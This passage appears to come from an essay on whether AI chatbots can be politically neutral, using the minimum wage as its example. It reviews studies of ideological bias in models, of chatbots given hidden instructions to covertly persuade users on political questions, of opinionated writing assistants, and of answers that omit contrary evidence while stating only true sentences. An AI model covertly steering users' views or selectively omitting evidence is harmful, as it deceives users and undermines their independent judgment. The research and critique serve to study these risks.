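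An accuracy standard can also expose a political lean. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected published findings about economic cause and effect and picked out 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Of the 20 models they tested, 17 predicted the findings more accurately when the result matched what supporters of intervention would expect. The commercial models averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy on those findings and 64.1 per cent on those that matched free-market expectations. The gap remained after the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the free-market findings.

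Critics can fairly call this a fault by the models' own standard, and developers could reduce it without deciding whose politics are right. But the researchers marked a prediction as correct if it matched the original study's finding, and that test works less well for the minimum wage, where two teams reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same data.

The remaining objection is that accuracy leaves some choices open, such as whether "jobs" means the number of jobs or the share of people who have one, or whether to call 40 in 1,000 small. Phillips-Brown would say that outside values have to complement the aim here, though they needn't override it. The critic can therefore keep a narrower rule, that no outside value may override the evidence. A developer would break that rule if it trained a model to deny job losses because its staff wanted higher wages, but not if it had to choose a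 default meaning of "jobs". This is a strong position, but it lets some outside values into factual answers.

### Letting users supply the values

Under the user-control version, the chatbot would report the estimates and let users decide how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay. It would also disclose its defaults, such as measuring employment by the number of jobs instead of the share of people in work. Trump's order has an exception for judgments that users can readily access, which relies on a similar idea. This version is inconsistent with the claim that the system has no values until a user brings some, because a default is a value that someone else has already chosen.

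Fisher and colleagues, who proposed the eight approximations of neutrality, rate disclosure of a system's biases as good for clarity and user control, but not for fairness or safety. Disclosure helps only if people who know about a bias can resist it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to conservative proposals than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less favourable. Most participants used the chatbot much like a search engine. About 81 per cent began by asking what the subject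 was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion.

In the other task, participants acted as the mayor of a city and divided money among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The models used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as safety or equality.

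About 54 per cent of the people who used a biased model recognized that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This suggests that disclosing bias may not reduce its influence, but the comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and measured opinions only right after the conversation.

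### Whether users control what they write and believe

Users seem to have the most control when a chatbot drafts text for them, because they can change the words. In the experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text for one side. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion.

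A later Cornell-led study found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's side even when they used none of its suggestions. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said the team had warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped".

People may not use their control even when asked to. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study of 1,501 British adults who gave their views on political proposals to an AI model, which wrote them up as a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time. Some were probably satisfied with it already, so this doesn't prove that the other 77 per cent of paragraphs misrepresented anyone.

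Believing that AI is a mere tool may make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing.

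These experiments exposed people to a persuader, which may rarely happen in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant to the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a broader scale of attitudes, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 21 points.

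The covert version failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten of its users never saw a basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But users whose conversations gave more openings for the subject were no more persuaded. The chatbot also wrote less about it, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

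This result gives the user-control version some support, because a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to promote a policy may achieve little. Velez and colleagues also found that users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. If so, critics of tuning also have less reason to worry that a developer's hidden preferences are changing public opinion.

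But the 21-point shift shows how far people's views can move once they are discussing a subject, and somebody who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage has already started that discussion. The open chatbot also changed participants' minds even though they found it obvious that it was trying to persuade them.

Neither figure applies directly to an ordinary answer about the minimum wage. Such an answer is about the subject, unlike most of the covert chatbot's conversations, but nobody has instructed the model to win an argument. The researchers measured the 21-point change immediately, whereas the effects of the covert arguments had often had time to fade. In one of their earlier tests, about social media, the effect had fallen by about two-fifths after three weeks. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive.

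People can change their minds without losing control of them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a chatbot shows a user good evidence of job losses and the user believes it, the user has learned something.

But users can inspect only the reasons the system gives them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat champion debaters mainly by supplying more information faster. A chatbot could describe ten real studies that found no job loss and leave out Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. Every sentence would be true, but the user would have no reason to look for the dispute. So the developer has to ensure that the answer itself discloses what the evidence leaves contested,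 because a notice elsewhere that the model may be biased doesn't tell the user what is missing.

### Adding as few values as possible

The minimal-values version allows a system to have some values, but requires developers to look for value judgments they can do without and to give reasons for the rest. This leads to some useful rules for reporting on the minimum wage. A model could report "13 jobs in 1,000" instead of "a small effect", because people disagree about what is small. It could also give both the number of jobs and the share of people in work when the choice between them changes the answer.

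Some judgments will remain. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of opinionated writing assistants, points out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. A short answer about the minimum wage can't mention every study, so the developer needs a rule for selecting them, such as preferring research on all low-paid workers to research on teenagers, and a reason for that rule.

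Under this version, critics can no longer object to tuning as such, because a developer may have to tune a model more to add fewer values. They would also have to examine safety rules one at a time. A rule against helping someone make a nerve agent reflects a non-epistemic value, but most critics would presumably accept the reason for it.

The word "few" is the weak point, because nobody knows how to count values. The single rule "Always agree with the user" would do more damage to answers about the minimum wage than ten detailed rules about citing economists. A developer who did not correct the gap that Lee and colleagues found would add no values, but its model would still be less reliable about findings that favour free markets.

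So justifying each value matters more than having few values. People outside the company have to be able to examine and dispute each justification, since almost any rule will seem reasonable to the people who wrote it.

### Choosing among many systems

Supporters of the choice-of-systems version can compare chatbots to newspapers, since a reader who takes one left-wing paper and one right-wing paper may get a fairer picture than either provides. This version requires several systems with different leans, users who know about the leans, and an easy way to switch. Its supporters give up the claim that any particular chatbot is neutral. They also give up most of the complaint about tuning, because each company could tune its model as it liked as long as others tuned theirs differently.

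Neutrality through diversity, which lets users choose among chatbots with different views, could work for whether the minimum wage should rise, but it works less well for whether a past increase eliminated jobs. If two chatbots mean the same thing by "jobs" and give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, and a user's preference for one answer doesn't make it true. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people like models that reinforce their existing views, so many users would probably choose the chatbot that agrees with them.

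The available systems also resemble one another. Of 20 models, 17 showed a gap in the same direction, so a user who consulted three of them could easily mistake a shared lean for independent confirmation. Government employees may have no choice of model, because their agency has already picked one.

Competition between chatbots might also reward persuasiveness rather than accuracy. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. They found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that the Claude models were the most persuasive. If a user asks several chatbots about the minimum wage, the most convincing answer may not be the one that best summarizes the evidence.

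Having several systems is still valuable as a check, because someone who gets two different answers at least learns that there is something to look into. Non-neutral sources can provide this benefit even if the collection isn't neutral either.

### A technology like print or markets

All four versions keep part of the comparison with a tool. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, instead compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. They reject the view that large models are intelligent agents.

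A market price is their clearest example. It condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and nobody needs to think that the market wants anything. But the price of fuel may leave out the harm from its carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax. Government statistics sort people into categories, which can contain oppressive assumptions. Both kinds of summary are useful because they omit details, but those omissions affect people's lives.

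A chatbot's answer about the minimum wage is also a summary. It draws on the work of economists, journalists and campaigners, and of the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, critics are right that the system has no purposes of its own, but it doesn't follow that it is neutral, because the values of the people whose work it combines can still affect the answer.

The claim that large models are not agents is less convincing now that companies sell models that carry out long tasks on their own. The point about values doesn't depend on that claim, because an agent trained on the same text would inherit the same omissions.

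The comparison also suggests where to look for remedies. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. These gave people ways to correct errors and limit abuses, though they didn't make newspapers or markets neutral. Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions didn't appear by themselves, and that a few owners of a new technology may keep most of its benefits. The history doesn't show what kind of institution would suit chatbots, which answer each person privately and in different words.

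### Why a lack of neutrality doesn't justify the tuning

Developers can't justify their choice of values just by saying that no system is neutral, so somebody's values have to go in, and theirs are as good as any. Every government budget reflects somebody's priorities, but nobody thinks that this justifies a particular budget. Critics can object to the values in a system without believing that a system could have none, just as people can object to a tax without believing that a country could do without taxes.

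The philosopher Louise Antony asked, if bias is everywhere, "what are we complaining about?" According to Phillips-Brown, the complaint is about which values a system uses, so people should ask whether the system may legitimately use a given value and what would result. Suppose a search company chooses a ranking method because it needs less computing power. Saving money may be a legitimate reason, but if the method pushes Black-owned businesses down the list, the company has to defend that effect too.

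The same questions apply to a chatbot that says minimum wages cause "little or no job loss". One developer might train it to say so because that is roughly the median result in the research, another because short answers cost less to produce, and a third because its staff want the minimum wage to rise. All three chatbots would give the same answer, and each developer had to choose some wording. But an opponent of minimum wages can dispute the first developer's reason with evidence, and has no reason to accept the third's.

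Each rule added in safety tuning therefore needs its own defence. The need for some standard of evidence doesn't justify a particular threshold, and the good reasons for refusing to help with a weapon don't justify refusing to answer a question about immigration. Developers who defend all their rules by saying that neutrality is impossible make the same kind of mistake as critics who treat every added value as a corruption.

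Critics can still object to who chose a rule, even when the rule is well justified. An economist might choose an excellent standard for summarizing research on wages, and users could still ask who gave a private company the authority to apply it to millions of conversations. Letting the government choose doesn't remove the problem, because officials have their own political interests, and a law that sets an aim for a system can't guarantee that the aim is good.

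The complaint is easier to answer for some choices than others. A developer can have the model present both sides of whether wages should rise and let users decide. For the question about jobs, the developer can publish its standard of evidence and let economists who disagree with each other challenge that standard. Outsiders can check whether the model follows it, and Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits to detect when a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. An audit can show that an answer has changed, but someone with no stake in the company still needs the power to make the company reverse the change.
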